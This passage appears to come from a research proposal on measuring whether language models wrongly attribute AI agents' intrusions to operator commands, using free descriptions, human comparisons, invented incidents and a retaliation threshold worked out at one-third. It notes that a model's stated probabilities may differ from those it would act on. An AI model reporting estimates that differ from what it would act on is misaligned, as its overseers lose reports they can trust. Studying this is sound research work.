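- Ask some observers to explain the incident in their own words before anyone mentions the four causes. A list that includes coincidence could hide the bias by reminding the model to consider it, which is why Rosset asked for free descriptions.
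- Give the same records to people, including officials if any will take part. A model that overestimates commands by ten points might still be a better adviser than a person who overestimates them by 20.
- Use invented incidents. A model will have read about the Cuban missile crisis, and could give the right answer about Major Anderson's plane from memory.

A scoring rule encourages honesty only if the observer wants a good score. Perrault and Wilder point out that it isn't clear what models want, and that researchers shouldn't assume the rewards that work on human volunteers will work on models. They suggest relying on a model's willingness to act as if it wanted the rewards described in a scenario, or training it to want them. Here the researcher could explain the Brier score to some observers, ask others only for their estimates, and compare the answers. If they differ, at least one set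 of numbers isn't what the model would use to make a decision.

A further stage would ask the observer to decide whether to retaliate against the agents' operator. Suppose retaliation prevents 10 units of damage if the operator commanded the intrusion and causes 5 units if it didn't. Retaliation is then worthwhile only if the probability of a command is above one-third (5 ÷ 15). An observer that estimates 60% from an uninformative record and retaliates is acting sensibly on a biased belief, so better estimates should stop it. Better estimates won't help with an observer that retaliates despite estimating only 20%.
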